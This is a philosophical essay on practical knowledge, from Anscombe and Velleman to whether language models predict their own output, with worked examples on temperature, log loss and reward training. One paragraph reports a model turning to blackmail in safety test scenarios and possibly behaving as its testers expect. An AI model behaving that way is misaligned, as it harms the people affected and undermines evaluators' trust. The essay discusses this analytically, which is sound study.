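The leaf's thought matches its movement only by luck. One way to exclude luck is to require a reliable link between intention and action. Kosuke Bishago's *Anscombe on Practical Knowledge* (2017) begins by asking how people can be justified in believing, without evidence, what they are actually doing and not merely what they intend. Bishago accepts that a reliable efficient-causal link is a large part of the answer, and proposes that practical knowledge is also the formal cause of the action. On this account, practical knowledge resembles the knowledge that makers are supposed to have of their artifacts. Artifacts are public objects, so the comparison supports the idea that practical knowledge is also about the public world.

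The proposal needs both the reliable link and the formal cause. A reliable link could explain why we trust someone who writes on a blackboard with her eyes shut to tell us what she is writing. But the man's intention to pump is just as reliably connected with the clicking of the pump, and reliability alone doesn't determine whether he is making it click intentionally. In Anscombe's story he is, because he has learned to beat out a rhythm with it and does so for fun. The formal cause picks out the descriptions under which an action is intentional, but without a real connection to the movements, the agent would be in the same position as the leaf.

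O'Connell (2020) argues in *I Do What Happens* that two recent accounts inspired by Anscombe, "Formalism" and "Normativism", fail to explain how practical knowledge produces its object without depending on observation, and that the explanation has to include know-how. The example of the woman at the blackboard makes this plausible. The same ability lets a practiced writer form the words and say which words she is forming, while a child still learning the letters has to look.

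Skill alone isn't enough for practical knowledge either, since Aquinas's builder may have the skill to build and never use it. Schwenkler therefore describes practical knowledge as a first-person way of knowing what is happening when one exercises such a skill.

### Aims and side effects

People also know many of the side effects of what they do. Paul compares two gardeners who work the same pump with the same movements. Both know that the water is poisoned and that the household, a gang of evil politicians, will drink it. The murderous gardener wants them dead so that better people can take power, while the indifferent gardener wants his wages. Each man knows, without observing himself, that he is refilling the cistern and thereby poisoning the household. Paul argues that if this knowledge gives an action its form, both men are intentionally poisoning the politicians. She calls this problem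 "deviant formal causation".

Paul objects that if we distinguish the gardeners by saying that the murderous one thinks of the poisoning as a means and the indifferent one thinks of it as a byproduct, we take for granted what a theory of action should explain, namely what it is to treat a result as an aim. Looking at how the men reasoned doesn't obviously help, because the indifferent gardener also took the poison into account when he decided to pump, even if he gave it no weight. He can even answer "Why are you poisoning them?" by explaining that he has to fill the cistern to get paid and there is no other water.

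The news about the old poison distinguishes the two men better, because the murderous gardener would look for a fresh supply and the indifferent one would keep pumping. Schwenkler gives Paul a similar answer, that knowledge of an aim and knowledge of a side effect can play different roles in what a person does. But this answer is a problem for anyone who wanted practical knowledge to be *only* a formal cause, because the gardeners now differ in what their knowledge leads them to do. Paul can fairly treat that difference as support for the causal theory, which has always explained aims by the efficient causation of intentions.

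On Campbell's proposal, the gardeners differ in the kind of knowledge they have. In her example, she is drinking her coffee and sloshing it out of the cup. She knows she is doing both, but she intends only the drinking. Campbell takes Anscombe's phrase "knowledge in intention" literally, so she counts only her knowledge of the drinking as practical. On this account, the murderous gardener has practical knowledge that he is poisoning people, while the indifferent gardener has only speculative knowledge of it.

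Most philosophers hold that whoever knows something also believes it, so Campbell needs a different theory of knowledge. She adapts John Hyman's theory that knowing a fact is being able to use it as a reason. Vashti, for example, can use the fact that she is making a soufflé as a reason to keep the oven door shut. Campbell suggests that this ability rests on beliefs in the speculative case and on intentions in the practical case. The theory also explains why agents don't seem to need evidence. Evidence helps bring a judgment into line with the facts, but an agent has to bring her performance into line with her judgment.

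It is hard to say what turns an intention into knowledge. The intended action has to be happening, but that may not be enough. Schwenkler imagines two pumps that look alike, only one of which supplies the politicians' house. By luck, the man has noticed only the right one, and he starts pumping. He intends to fill the house's cistern and is filling it, but Schwenkler thinks he doesn't know that he is. Campbell would have to either explain why the man can't use this fact as a reason or accept that he knows it.

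Intentions can also concern the future. On Monday, Vashti may know that she is going to make a soufflé on Tuesday, but there is no cooking yet for her knowledge to give a form to. This is one reason to take seriously Setiya's claim in *Anscombe on Practical Knowledge* that practical knowledge is a formal cause only when its object is "formally the description of an executed intention". If Setiya is right, being a formal cause is not what makes knowledge practical, even if practical knowledge of a present action is always a formal cause.

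### The carbon copier

All these accounts assume that people know what they are intentionally doing. The best-known reason to doubt this is Davidson's carbon copier, who seems to make legible copies intentionally without knowing that he is making them. *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success* (Kirley, 2022) describes him as pressing hard on the stack to make ten copies, with no confidence that he is succeeding.

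The philosophers Michael Thompson and Will Small reply that the story conflates two cases. In the normal case, a man who found that only six copies were legible would take those out and write again on the rest. He is making ten copies throughout, just as I can be driving to your house while I take a wrong turn, or even if I have an accident and never arrive. He also knows that he is making them, though he doesn't know whether the first attempt will be enough. In the other case, he has only one attempt. Thompson and Small concede that this man doesn't know he is making ten copies, but they deny that he makes them intentionally and compare him to someone who wins the lottery.

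Kirley objects that they have confused luck with surprise. Suppose you name a number from one to six, roll a die, and win if your number doesn't come up. You have a five-in-six chance and would hardly be surprised to win, but you wouldn't win intentionally. A dancer with stage fright may be astonished to land a difficult step that she has practiced for months, but she still lands it intentionally. The difference is that she knows how. She may not know that she knows how, just as a pianist who hasn't played for years can wonder whether she still knows how to play the *Moonlight Sonata* and sit down to find out.

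The desperate copier is more like the dancer than the lottery winner. He uses a skill that would probably work again in similar conditions, and pressing hard is a sensible way to get through a thick stack. Kirley concludes that if intentional action requires practical knowledge, that knowledge can't be the ordinary kind, which a lack of confidence rules out.

Critics have also argued against the knowledge requirement without relying on doubtful cases. According to Kirley, Juan Piñeros Glasscock argued in 2020 that conditions can change gradually until a person is no longer doing what she thinks she is doing, and that just before that point her belief is true but too nearly false to be knowledge. Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese replied in 2021 that a carefully stated knowledge requirement survives this argument. In *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, Shepherd and Carter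 reject any strong version of the requirement, using a new kind of case that focuses on the agent's control.

I think people can probably act intentionally without knowing what they are doing under every description they intend. Less of Anscombe's view depends on denying this than one might expect. The desperate copier knows that he is writing and pressing hard, and he thinks of both as ways of making ten copies. Without that thought, he wouldn't be making copies intentionally, however many came out. Schwenkler calls such a thought a "practical self-conception" and allows that it can fall short of knowledge.

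### What the agent perceives

The copier could end his doubts by looking at the bottom sheet. Anscombe would class what he learned as speculative, since she thought observation was "merely an aid" to action, as the eyes are an aid in writing. Schwenkler disagrees. He imagines that the man at the pump has a gauge showing the amount of poison in the house's water. The man sees the amount rising and so knows that he is filling the right cistern. Schwenkler counts this knowledge as practical because the man also uses what he sees to decide whether to keep pumping.

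In *The Role of Observation in Practical Knowledge*, Li (2026) distinguishes three roles for observation. Li accepts that observation can enable an action, as light enables reading, but rejects the idea that it is evidence of what one is doing, because that would make the agent a spectator of her own action. Li argues that observation can instead be a constitutive part of practical knowledge.

The argument builds on Haddock's *Knowledge Aided by Observation*. A man might hear that someone is ringing a bell, work out that he is that person, and conclude that he is ringing it. His conclusion would be true, but he would have reached it in the wrong way for it to be practical knowledge. On Haddock's account, as Li explains it, someone who intentionally rings a bell knows himself directly and the bell through his senses, in a single act of knowledge. He perceives the bell from the position of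 an agent, not a bystander.

Li uses Jean-Paul Sartre to describe what perceiving as an agent is like. Sartre held that a man running for a tram sees a "tram-needing-to-be-caught", rather than first seeing a tram and then deciding what to do about it. Li applies this to writing. The writer sees the margins as barriers and the blank space as a place to write, and each stroke guides the next. A person who writes with her eyes shut still perceives this way through touch, though more crudely.

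This is a better description of writing than Anscombe's, in which the writer uses their eyes mostly to check that the words are legible, and it supports Schwenkler's point about guidance. It is weaker support for the claim that perception is *part* of practical knowledge, because someone can see a tram as needing to be caught and not try to catch it. Similarly, seeing a window as to be opened isn't yet knowing that one is opening it. The gauge example also counts against Li's rejection of evidence. The man relies on the gauge as evidence, but he is hardly a spectator of the poisoning, since he is carrying it out and would correct it if the level stopped rising.

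### Five tests for practical knowledge

These disputes suggest five tests of whether a candidate for practical knowledge is practical. Passing them doesn't show that the candidate is knowledge, because the desperate copier's hesitant thought about his ten copies could pass all five.

1. Its object is in the knower's power. This comes from Aquinas, and Schwenkler uses it to exclude the leaves. It is the least controversial of the tests, although the man sliding down the bank might pass it.

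2. It aims at producing that object. Aquinas's merely curious builder fails this test. Schwenkler and Anscombe both rely on it, but it is an open question whether an aim is anything more than a disposition to bring something about.

3. It guides and corrects the performance. This is Schwenkler's answer to the leaves. Philosophers who read Anscombe as Campbell does, with practical knowledge as a formal cause and not an efficient one, can dispute this test. One can also ask whether an intention and ordinary perception would do the guiding without it.

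4. It supplies the description under which the action is intentional, and the means-end order. This is Anscombe's own claim in section 48, which Moran and Newstead develop. Paul's gardeners are the main objection to treating it as sufficient, and on Setiya's reading some practical knowledge doesn't do it at all.

5. It belongs to the one who acts. In Anscombe's example, a wife's shopping list can direct her husband's shopping without being his knowledge of it. Haddock and Li add that he has to know the action as his own directly, and not by identifying himself as the person someone has seen doing it. Philosophers broadly accept that practical knowledge is first-personal in this way, but they disagree about whether it can also rest on observation. Anscombe thought that it couldn't, and Schwenkler's man with the gauge is a good reason to think that it can.

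## Intention as a prediction that makes itself true

In *Practical Reflection* (1989), the American philosopher David Velleman argued that an intention is a kind of prediction, although these tests make practical knowledge sound unlike one. On his view, an agent who intends to do something believes that she will do it, and knows that having this belief will lead her to do it. A stranger can also predict what she will do, but that prediction needn't guide anything. If Velleman is right, a language model may be closer to having practical knowledge than it first seems, because its predictions also help to bring about what they predict.

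### Doing what one expects to do

Holton (2009) quotes Velleman's three-part definition of intention in his lecture notes, *Velleman on Intention*. The agent's expectation brings about what she expects, she has it because she wants it to come true, and she understands that it is an expectation of this kind. Holton explains the second part with an insomniac whose belief that he won't fall asleep keeps him awake, and who realizes that it does. Nobody would say that he intends to stay awake. If he believed it because he wanted to stay awake, it would be much more plausible that he intended to.

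Velleman thinks a belief about what one will do can make one do it because people want to know what they are doing. Suppose a woman gets up from her desk expecting to go to the kitchen. If she wandered into the hall instead, she couldn't account for what she was doing, so the expectation gives her some inclination to go to the kitchen. Velleman (2004) argues in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason* that an agent makes sure of knowing what he is doing by not doing anything until he knows that he is going to do it. He describes this as practical knowledge "of the sort that causes what is known", and adds that it works through the agent's inclination to do what he thinks he will do. Aquinas also held that a form in the mind has no effect without an inclination, but he meant the will's inclination to a particular thing, such as a house. The inclination Velleman relies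 on is the same whatever the agent expects to do.

An accurate description of one's behavior isn't enough to satisfy this desire. Velleman imagines someone shopping for yet another pair of shoes. "Buying shoes I don't need" would be a true answer to "What am I doing?", but it would leave the shopper as puzzled as before. Velleman therefore counts the fact that he doesn't need the shoes as a reason against buying them. On his theory, reasons for an action are considerations that would let the agent understand why she was doing it, and they often refer to a motive she already has. The woman's hunger, for example, explains her trip to the kitchen. Her hunger moves her, and so does her understanding of herself as someone who is going to the kitchen because she is hungry.

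### Soup or salad

A diner who can have either soup or salad will have whichever one she believes she will have, so either belief would be correct. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom, and Holton's *Velleman* quotes his explanation of how it differs from freedom in the usual sense. The future is causally open if the present state of the world and the laws of nature leave it undetermined, and epistemically open if they leave more than one way to describe it correctly. Velleman thinks agents face an epistemically open future even if it is not causally open. Something in the diner's brain may already have determined that she will believe she is having soup, but she would also have been right if she had believed she was having salad.

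But the diner has to form her belief before she has any evidence for it. In *Intention as Faith*, Langton (2004) compares intention to the faith of William James's stranded mountain climber, who can escape only by a terrible leap. He has never made one like it, so he has no evidence that he can, but confidence would steady his feet and doubt would make him fall. As Holton reports it, Langton worries both about whether anyone can form a belief in this way and about whether they should. Suppose a box contains a card that will have whatever color you believe it has. It is hard to see how you could form a belief about its color. In *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, Antill (2016) explains that you will be right whatever you believe, so the aim of being right gives you no reason to believe that the card is red rather than green.

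Velleman replies that a belief can aim at the truth without following evidence. Marušić and Schwenkler's *Intending is Believing* discusses a passage in which he distinguishes accepting something so as to "reflect the truth" from accepting it so as to "create the truth". People usually need evidence first because without it they might believe something false. The diner doesn't run that risk. Once she believes that she will have soup, she also has evidence for it, because she knows that she does what she expects to do.

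This doesn't fully answer the objection. Antill (2018), in *Epistemic freedom revisited*, distinguishes the aim of acquiring a true belief from the aim of believing what is true. The diner knows that she will end up with a true belief, but she still needs some basis for believing that she will have soup rather than that she won't.

Antill suggests that the diner can base her belief that she will have soup on what would be good about having it. He distinguishes this from wishful thinking. A pragmatic reason shows that it would be useful to *believe* something, as when believing in recovery would cheer up a patient, whereas what Antill calls an optimistic reason shows that it would be good if the belief were *true*. When having soup is up to her, the diner can settle whether she will have it by considering the cold weather, and so come to believe that she will. Marušić and Schwenkler defend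 a similar view. In their example, one student believes she will fail an exam because she hasn't studied, and another believes it because failing would impress someone she likes. Only the second student's belief is an intention, because it rests on what she finds desirable about failing.

This seems to be the best version of the theory, but it makes the word "prediction" misleading. People normally assess a prediction by the evidence for it, but here the agent relies on what makes the outcome worth bringing about.

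Langton also objects to the role Velleman gives the desire for self-knowledge. On his theory, someone who intends to buy butter believes that she will buy it, and this belief makes her buy it because she aims to know what she is doing. But if you asked whether she was putting the butter in her basket in order to know what she was doing, she would say no. Velleman compares this aim to the aim of avoiding pain, which guides people's movements without their thinking about it. Langton replies that people would readily agree that they had been avoiding pain, whereas the shopper would deny that she aims to know what she is doing. If Velleman is right, she is mistaken about why she is acting every time she acts on an intention. She could still be right that she is buying butter, but the objection is serious for a theory of practical knowledge because Anscombe identified intentional actions partly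 by the answers people give when asked why they are doing something.

### "Will I?" and "Shall I?"

Hieronymi's draft paper *Prediction and Decision* (2026) compares predicting that you will lose a match with deciding to throw it. Either way, you expect to lose. But you predict a loss on evidence, such as your opponent's skill, whereas you decide to lose because something seems to count in favor of losing. Hieronymi argues that the evidence bears on whether you will lose, which anyone can ask, while the reasons for deciding bear on whether *to* lose, which only you can ask.

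Hieronymi uses a thought experiment to show that an answer to one question can't stand in for an answer to the other, since "no amount of knowing amounts to deciding". Neuroscientists put a chip in your brain that lets them control your thoughts, and they tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will go, but this prediction doesn't get you out of your chair. For you to walk intentionally, the scientists also have to make you decide to walk, because you don't make that decision by predicting it.

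She doesn't conclude that people have to forget their predictions when they make decisions. Suppose you pay the neuroscientists to ensure that you decide to go for a walk every morning at 7:30. One cold morning you decide to stay on the couch, though you remain confident that they will change your mind. At 7:30 you think you may as well go. You were certain all along that you would decide to walk, but you still had to decide. By contrast, someone who has a 30% chance of developing an illness, and can do nothing to affect it, is uncertain about their future but has nothing to decide. So whether an outcome is certain is a separate question from whether it is up to someone. For the same reason, an output distribution that leaves several tokens possible doesn't show that any of them is up to the model.

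Hieronymi's experiment refutes the idea that any confident prediction of one's own behavior is an intention, which Velleman never held. Your belief that you will go for a walk is based on what the scientists told you, not on your wanting to go, so he could agree that you haven't decided. The remaining disagreement is about whether a decision is a belief at all. Marušić and Schwenkler think there is one question, about what you are going to do, and that you can answer it on two kinds of grounds. Hieronymi is tempted to say that when you settle whether to walk, you commit yourself to bringing about a change rather than affirm a proposition about yourself. In *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, Clark defends a position in between, arguing that anyone who intends to do something believes that she will do it, but that the belief isn't part of the intention.

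Her argument is a bigger problem for Ratoff's *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason* (2023), which tries to reduce all practical reasoning to prediction from evidence. On his view, people have learned from experience that they pursue certain outcomes for their own sake. They infer that they will pursue these outcomes again, and then work out what they are most likely to do to bring them about. Ratoff recognizes that evidence that someone will do something isn't always a reason to do it. A guest who has offended many hosts has evidence that she will offend the next one, but no reason to do it. He therefore counts evidence as a reason only if it is evidence that someone will pursue an end or take a means to one, and only if it helps to produce the action in the right way. But someone with plenty of evidence that she pursues other people's approval for its own sake could still ask whether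 to go on pursuing it, and more evidence of the same kind wouldn't settle the question.

Ratoff notes that his view may follow from prediction-error minimization, a theory in neuroscience. It holds that all the mind fundamentally does is make predictions and correct its picture of the world when they differ from what it senses. In a related theory, active inference, movements depend on predictions of those movements. Several writers on AI have used these ideas to think about language models.

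### Language models as self-predictors

In 2019 the AI researcher Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a prediction machine whose forecasts can affect what they forecast. In 2023 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described language models as "atypical" active inference agents. The 2026 post *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* makes the most direct attempt to define what a language model does and is trying to do in terms of its predictions about itself.

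The post starts from the claim that language models have no utility function, meaning no fixed ranking of outcomes that they try to satisfy. Instead, they produce the most coherent continuation of the situation as they interpret it. The main example is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google researchers tested in scenarios that tempted it to behave unethically. The model often recognized that a scenario was artificial, but it still behaved unethically in about a quarter of the cases where it thought it was being evaluated. In one test, which gave the AI in the scenario material for blackmail, the model wrote in its reasoning, "This perfectly fits the scenario." The post explains this as a model working out what kind of story it is in and continuing it. This explanation is reasonable, but a model that wanted to do what its testers seemed to expect could write the same thing.

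Besides continuing stories, models now use tools and carry out tasks that developers train them to do, so they have to anticipate the consequences of their output. They also have to anticipate what people think of them. The post argues that these pressures lead a model to represent itself and predict its own behavior. It then defines actions and goals for any predictor that does this and has an actuator, meaning some way to affect the world.

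An action is a belief that is more likely to be true if the predictor holds it. "I grab that glass of water" is an action if the predictor grabs the glass whenever it believes it will. A goal is a belief about an outcome that the predictor considers probable and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated." "The sun will rise" isn't a goal because it doesn't depend on what the predictor does, and "I will freeze" isn't one because the predictor considers it improbable.

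An appendix to the post corrects an obvious problem with the first definition. If believing that I will be hydrated leads me to drink, that belief also makes itself true, but being hydrated isn't something I do. The appendix therefore narrows the definition to the smallest set of beliefs through which all the others affect the actuator. This set is what statisticians call a Markov blanket: if you knew every belief in it, knowing the predictor's other beliefs wouldn't help you predict the actuator any better. The set includes the belief about grabbing the glass but not the belief about being hydrated, which affects the predictor's hand only through the belief about the glass.

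This is not yet a full mathematical theory, according to the post. It lacks a worked-out account of how different parts of a predictor could predict one another without circularity. It also doesn't cover goals that seem unlikely at first. A child who dreams of an Olympic medal probably doesn't expect to win one, but the definition requires her to expect it. The post suggests that such a goal is a strong bias toward one belief, which makes her other beliefs, such as those about diet and exercise, adjust to fit it.

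The post's definition of a goal also covers foreseen side effects, a problem the post doesn't address. The gardener who pumps only for his wages expects the household to be poisoned and knows that this depends on his pumping, so by the post's definition, poisoning them is one of his goals. The insomniac is a similar problem, because his belief that he will stay awake makes itself true, and the post has nothing like the desire that Velleman uses to exclude such cases. A defender could appeal to bias and say that the gardener's other beliefs don't adjust to preserve the belief that the household will be poisoned. If the water turned out to be clean, he would change that belief and carry on pumping. This answer is promising, but the bias would then function as an aim, and it would be harder to maintain that everything is prediction.

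The definitions also apply only to a system that has beliefs about its own beliefs. The output distribution in the butter example contains no claim that its probabilities will affect which word comes next. The activations may contain something like this claim, but the definitions don't show that they do.

### When accuracy is free

The output distribution is a perfectly calibrated forecast of the model's own next token, at least when the operator has set T = 1 and excluded no tokens. A forecaster is calibrated if things she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters need skill and data to achieve this, but the model's forecasts are calibrated because the sampler uses the same probabilities to draw the token. When the forward pass gives butter a probability of 0.705, butter follows in 70.5% of runs. The forecast would be just as well calibrated if the model had given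 milk 0.9 and butter 0.1.

Demski (2023), in *FixDT*, provides a way to state this exactly. Let $p$ be the distribution that a forecaster holds, and let $f(p)$ be the distribution of what actually happens when she holds it. Her forecast is accurate if

$$f(p) = p$$

A distribution with this property is called a fixed point of $f$. A weather forecaster doesn't affect the weather, so $f(p)$ is the same for every $p$, and only one forecast is accurate. For a language model at T = 1, $f(p) = p$ for every $p$, so every distribution is a fixed point. This is a mathematical version of the diner's epistemic freedom, and Antill's objection applies to it too, because every distribution is accurate and accuracy therefore gives no basis for choosing one over another.

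Something else therefore has to select one. In Demski's theory, the agent first rules out any distribution that isn't a fixed point and then chooses the one with the best expected results. Antill's diner chooses based on what would be good. In a language model, the weights and the text determine the distribution. The model therefore favors butter because of its weights and the text, not because butter is the more accurate prediction of what it will write.

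Demski points out that a learner in this situation can't improve by observing the results. He considers actuators that simply copy the agent's probabilities, as the sampler does at T = 1. Every distribution is then a fixed point, but none of them attracts or repels a learner that starts nearby. Suppose a model learns from its own output by moving each probability a tenth of the way toward the token that appeared. Butter's probability rises from 0.705 to about 0.735 if butter appears, and falls to about 0.635 if another token does. The expected probability is still 0.705, but over many rounds the random steps add up until one token has almost all the probability. That token is butter in about 70% of cases and margarine in about 26%. The model's forecasts are calibrated at every step, but it learns nothing about which word is better.

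### A reward for being predictable

Training usually measures a prediction by its log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that appeared. In the butter example the loss is 0.349 for butter, 1.349 for margarine and 3.349 for milk, in units called nats. If tokens come from a distribution $q$, the average loss is

$$-\sum_v q(v)\ln p(v)$$

When a model learns from text that people wrote, changing $p$ doesn't change $q$, and the average loss is lowest when $p$ equals $q$. But if the tokens come from the model itself at T = 1, $q$ is $p$, and the formula gives the entropy of $p$, a measure of how spread out it is. In the butter example, the entropy is 0.705 × 0.349 + 0.259 × 1.349 + 0.035 × 3.349, or about 0.714 nats. The loss would be 0 if the model gave either butter or milk a probability of 1.

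A model that received a reward for predicting its own output would therefore do best by becoming completely predictable. This depends on how the training assigns credit. If it adjusts only the forecast for each token that appeared, and ignores the forecast's effect on which tokens appear, the average adjustment is zero. In symbols, with $\nabla$ for the direction of change in the weights,

$$\sum_v p(v)\,\nabla \ln p(v) = \sum_v \nabla p(v) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

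because the probabilities always add up to 1. If the training also gives the model credit for producing tokens that are easy to predict, it pushes the model toward certainty. Writing the same word over and over would be an excellent strategy.

Velleman's agents avoid the same problem because they want to understand what they do in terms of their motives. Someone who wanted only to predict herself correctly could stay in bed all day, but a hungry person who wanted to understand herself would be baffled if she stayed in bed for no reason. This answer works because she has motives before she makes any predictions, and accuracy about one's own output does not provide such motives by itself.

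### At other temperatures

All this holds only at T = 1. The table shows how well the T = 1 distribution predicts the output at other values of T. Its last column gives the average loss of a forecast that takes the sampler's T into account.

| Setting | Frequency of butter | Average loss of the T = 1 distribution (nats) | Average loss of an accurate forecast (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0.349 | 0 |
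| T = 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.474 | 0.380 |
| T = 1 | 0.705 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| T = 2 | 0.547 | 1.046 | 0.953 |

The T = 1 distribution has a lower loss on output sampled at T = 0.5 than on output sampled at T = 1, even though it underestimates how often butter appears at T = 0.5. This happens because butter already had the highest probability, and the lower temperature makes it more common. A low loss on a model's own output is therefore not even a reliable sign of calibration.

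Adjusting the model's probabilities to match how often each token was sampled would also change those frequencies. At T = 0.5, the sampler in effect squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model's probability for butter were raised from 0.705 to 0.879 to match its sampled frequency, butter would then appear 98.2% of the time, and the next correction would bring it closer still to 100%. At T = 2, the same kind of correction would push the three tokens toward equal probabilities. Demski describes a similar problem with an imaginary news network whose reports on failing banks can themselves cause bank runs. The number of runs keeps coming out about 5% above the forecasts, so honest reporters keep raising their forecasts, and more banks fail.

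When a model samples at temperature 1, its output distribution matches the frequencies of its tokens because the distribution determines those frequencies. Practical knowledge requires the same direction of dependence. But the distribution determines the frequencies whatever probabilities it contains, so this can't show that the model has a reason for favoring one token, or that anything in the model represents the next token as the model's own doing.

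Calibration is also a weaker achievement than the truth of an intention on Velleman's theory. The diner believes that she will have soup. If the kitchen has run out, her belief is false and she has to reconsider. A distribution that gives butter 0.705 doesn't become false when the sampler draws margarine, which it gave 0.259. A distribution that gave butter a probability of 1 would be more like the diner's belief, because it would rule out every other outcome. But if such certainty were enough for practical knowledge, a model stuck repeating a single word would have as much of it as any system could.

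## From predicting text to producing it: where a mistake lies

Anscombe distinguished the shopper's list from the detective's by asking whether to correct the list or the basket when they disagree. This test is hard to apply to a finished output distribution, because a distribution that gives "butter" a probability of 0.705 is compatible with whatever word the sampler draws. The test is easier to apply to training, which consists of corrections. Developers compare the network's output with something and adjust the weights, and what they compare it with changes between stages of training.

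### Training on finished text

The first stage is pretraining. Developers take text that people have written, give the network the beginning, and hide the next token. The network computes its distribution over possible next tokens. If the hidden token is "margarine", to which the network gave a probability of 0.259, the log loss is 1.349. To reduce the loss, the training procedure pushes the actual token's logit up in proportion to $1-p$ and every other logit down in proportion to that token's own $p$. Here it pushes margarine up by 0.741, butter down by 0.705 and milk down by 0.035. It does this by changing the weights slightly so that the logits move in these directions.

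Training never corrects the text, so any error is in the network's predicted distribution. If the writer misspelled "margarine", the network has to learn to predict the misspelling, just as the detective has to write down the wrong packet if that is what the man bought. A single mismatch needn't be an error, since even a perfect forecaster who gives "margarine" a probability of 0.259 will usually see another word. If "margarine" does follow in 25.9% of similar texts, the updates that raise and lower its probability cancel out on average.

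The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that the hidden word is already "locked in" when the network guesses it. The guess therefore can't make itself true the way the diner's belief that she will have soup can. Pretraining also doesn't reward forecasts that would come true if somebody acted on them, so this stage is entirely speculative in Aquinas's terms.

### The same computation with nothing to match

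When the model generates text, there is no hidden token. The network does what it did in pretraining, and the sampler turns the result into a word. Byrnes's essay *Foom & Doom 2* calls this a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior", in which an observation that the next letter is "a" becomes a tendency to output "a". The essay contrasts this with people, whose predictions of what they will hear are separate from the commands they send to their mouths. A pretrained model also imitates without wanting to, whereas people imitate one another only when they want to. You might take up skateboarding because someone you admire does it, or avoid it because someone you despise does.

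Suppose the detective starts to write his list in advance, as a forecast of what the man will buy, and a grocer gets hold of it and delivers whatever is on it. The list now causes groceries to arrive. If the grocer delivers butter when the list has "margarine", the mistake is in the delivery. But only the grocer has put the list to a practical use. The detective is still doing what he did before, and he may not know that the grocer exists.

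A model with only pretraining seems to be in the detective's position. The fact that its computation hasn't changed isn't enough to show this, because Aquinas held that the same intellect is speculative or practical depending on what it directs its knowledge to. His builder can therefore become practical without learning anything, but he does so by starting to use what he knows for building. With the model, the operator connects the sampler, and nothing in the network needs to change. Frost's (2012) dissertation argues that mistakes in judgment and mistakes in performance differ in the norms that partly make up each activity. The pretrained network has only one norm, which is to match the text, so by that standard too it is in the detective's position.

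There is also a more technical reason to think that such a model remains a spectator. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe two boxes, one with a prize in it and the other with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Someone trains a predictor on records of the expert's choices and then lets it choose, without telling it where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of one half, and suppose the draw comes out as box 1. In the records, an opened box always held the prize, so by Bayes' rule

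$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{1 chosen}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1$$

The predictor is now certain that the prize is in the box it chose, although the prize is equally likely to be in either box. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had chosen that one. It treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, like a shopper who finds margarine in his hand and concludes that it must have been on his list. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, and they illustrate it with an imaginary restaurant chatbot that keeps telling a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu after he has corrected it.

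To fix this, Ortega and colleagues treat the system's own choices as interventions and other people's as observations. The system's own choice isn't evidence of what was already the case, so the system doesn't update on it, and the probability of a prize stays at one half until it opens the box. This requires the system to track which parts of the history are its own actions. The problem doesn't arise if the context already contains whatever the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues compare this tracking with the copy of each motor command that the brain is thought to send to its sensory areas, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

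### Training on a reward

After pretraining, developers usually train the model with reinforcement learning. The model writes something, a reward function scores it, and the training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Engineers call a network trained this way a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions.

The arithmetic is surprisingly close to that of pretraining. Both procedures adjust the weights to change the probability of a particular token. But in pretraining the token comes from somebody else's text, and in reinforcement learning it comes from the model, with the reward $r$ determining how hard to push. The average adjustment is

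$$\sum_v p(v)\,r(v)\,\nabla \ln p(v)$$

If every token earned the same reward, this would be zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. The model therefore learns only from differences in reward between its outputs.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what happens if reward is all that counts. The best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or shares it among several if they tie. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a number $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\ln(p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{old}})$ over the new model's outputs. The best policy is then

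$$p_{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(x)\,\exp(r(x)/\beta)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose developers want the shopping sentence to end with margarine. They set a reward of 1 for margarine and 0 for anything else, with $\beta$ = 0.5. The factor is exp(2), or 7.39, for margarine and 1 for the other words. Multiplying each word's probability by its factor gives 0.705 for butter, 1.917 for margarine and 0.035 for milk. Dividing these by their sum, 2.658, gives the third row of the table.

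| Training | Butter | Margarine | Milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Reward, β = 2 | 0.604 | 0.366 | 0.030 |
| Reward, β = 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.721 | 0.013 |
| Reward, β = 0.1 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 |

At $\beta$ = 0.5, reward minus penalty is 0.26 for a model that doesn't change, 0.33 for one that always writes "margarine", and 0.49 for the one in the table. The formula amounts to adding $r/\beta$, here 2, to margarine's old logit. So one part of the new logit came from matching a record and the other from a score for performance.

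If the model now writes "butter", it gets no reward, and the mistake is in what it wrote. It hasn't misreported anything, because there was no text for it to report. The training procedure changes the weights, as it did in pretraining, but here the purpose is to change what the model will write next time. One complication is that the best policy at $\beta$ = 0.5 still writes "butter" about a quarter of the time, and further training wouldn't change that, whereas we would expect a shopper who came home with butter on every fourth trip to explain why.

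Korbak and colleagues think that "policy" is the wrong word for such a model. They read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and exp($r/\beta$) as the evidence, so the trained model is still a forecaster, with an updated forecast. They also point out that training on reward without the penalty makes text degenerate, while some methods that minimize a divergence work well even though they are not reinforcement learning. If they are right, one might say that the model is still a detective after training.

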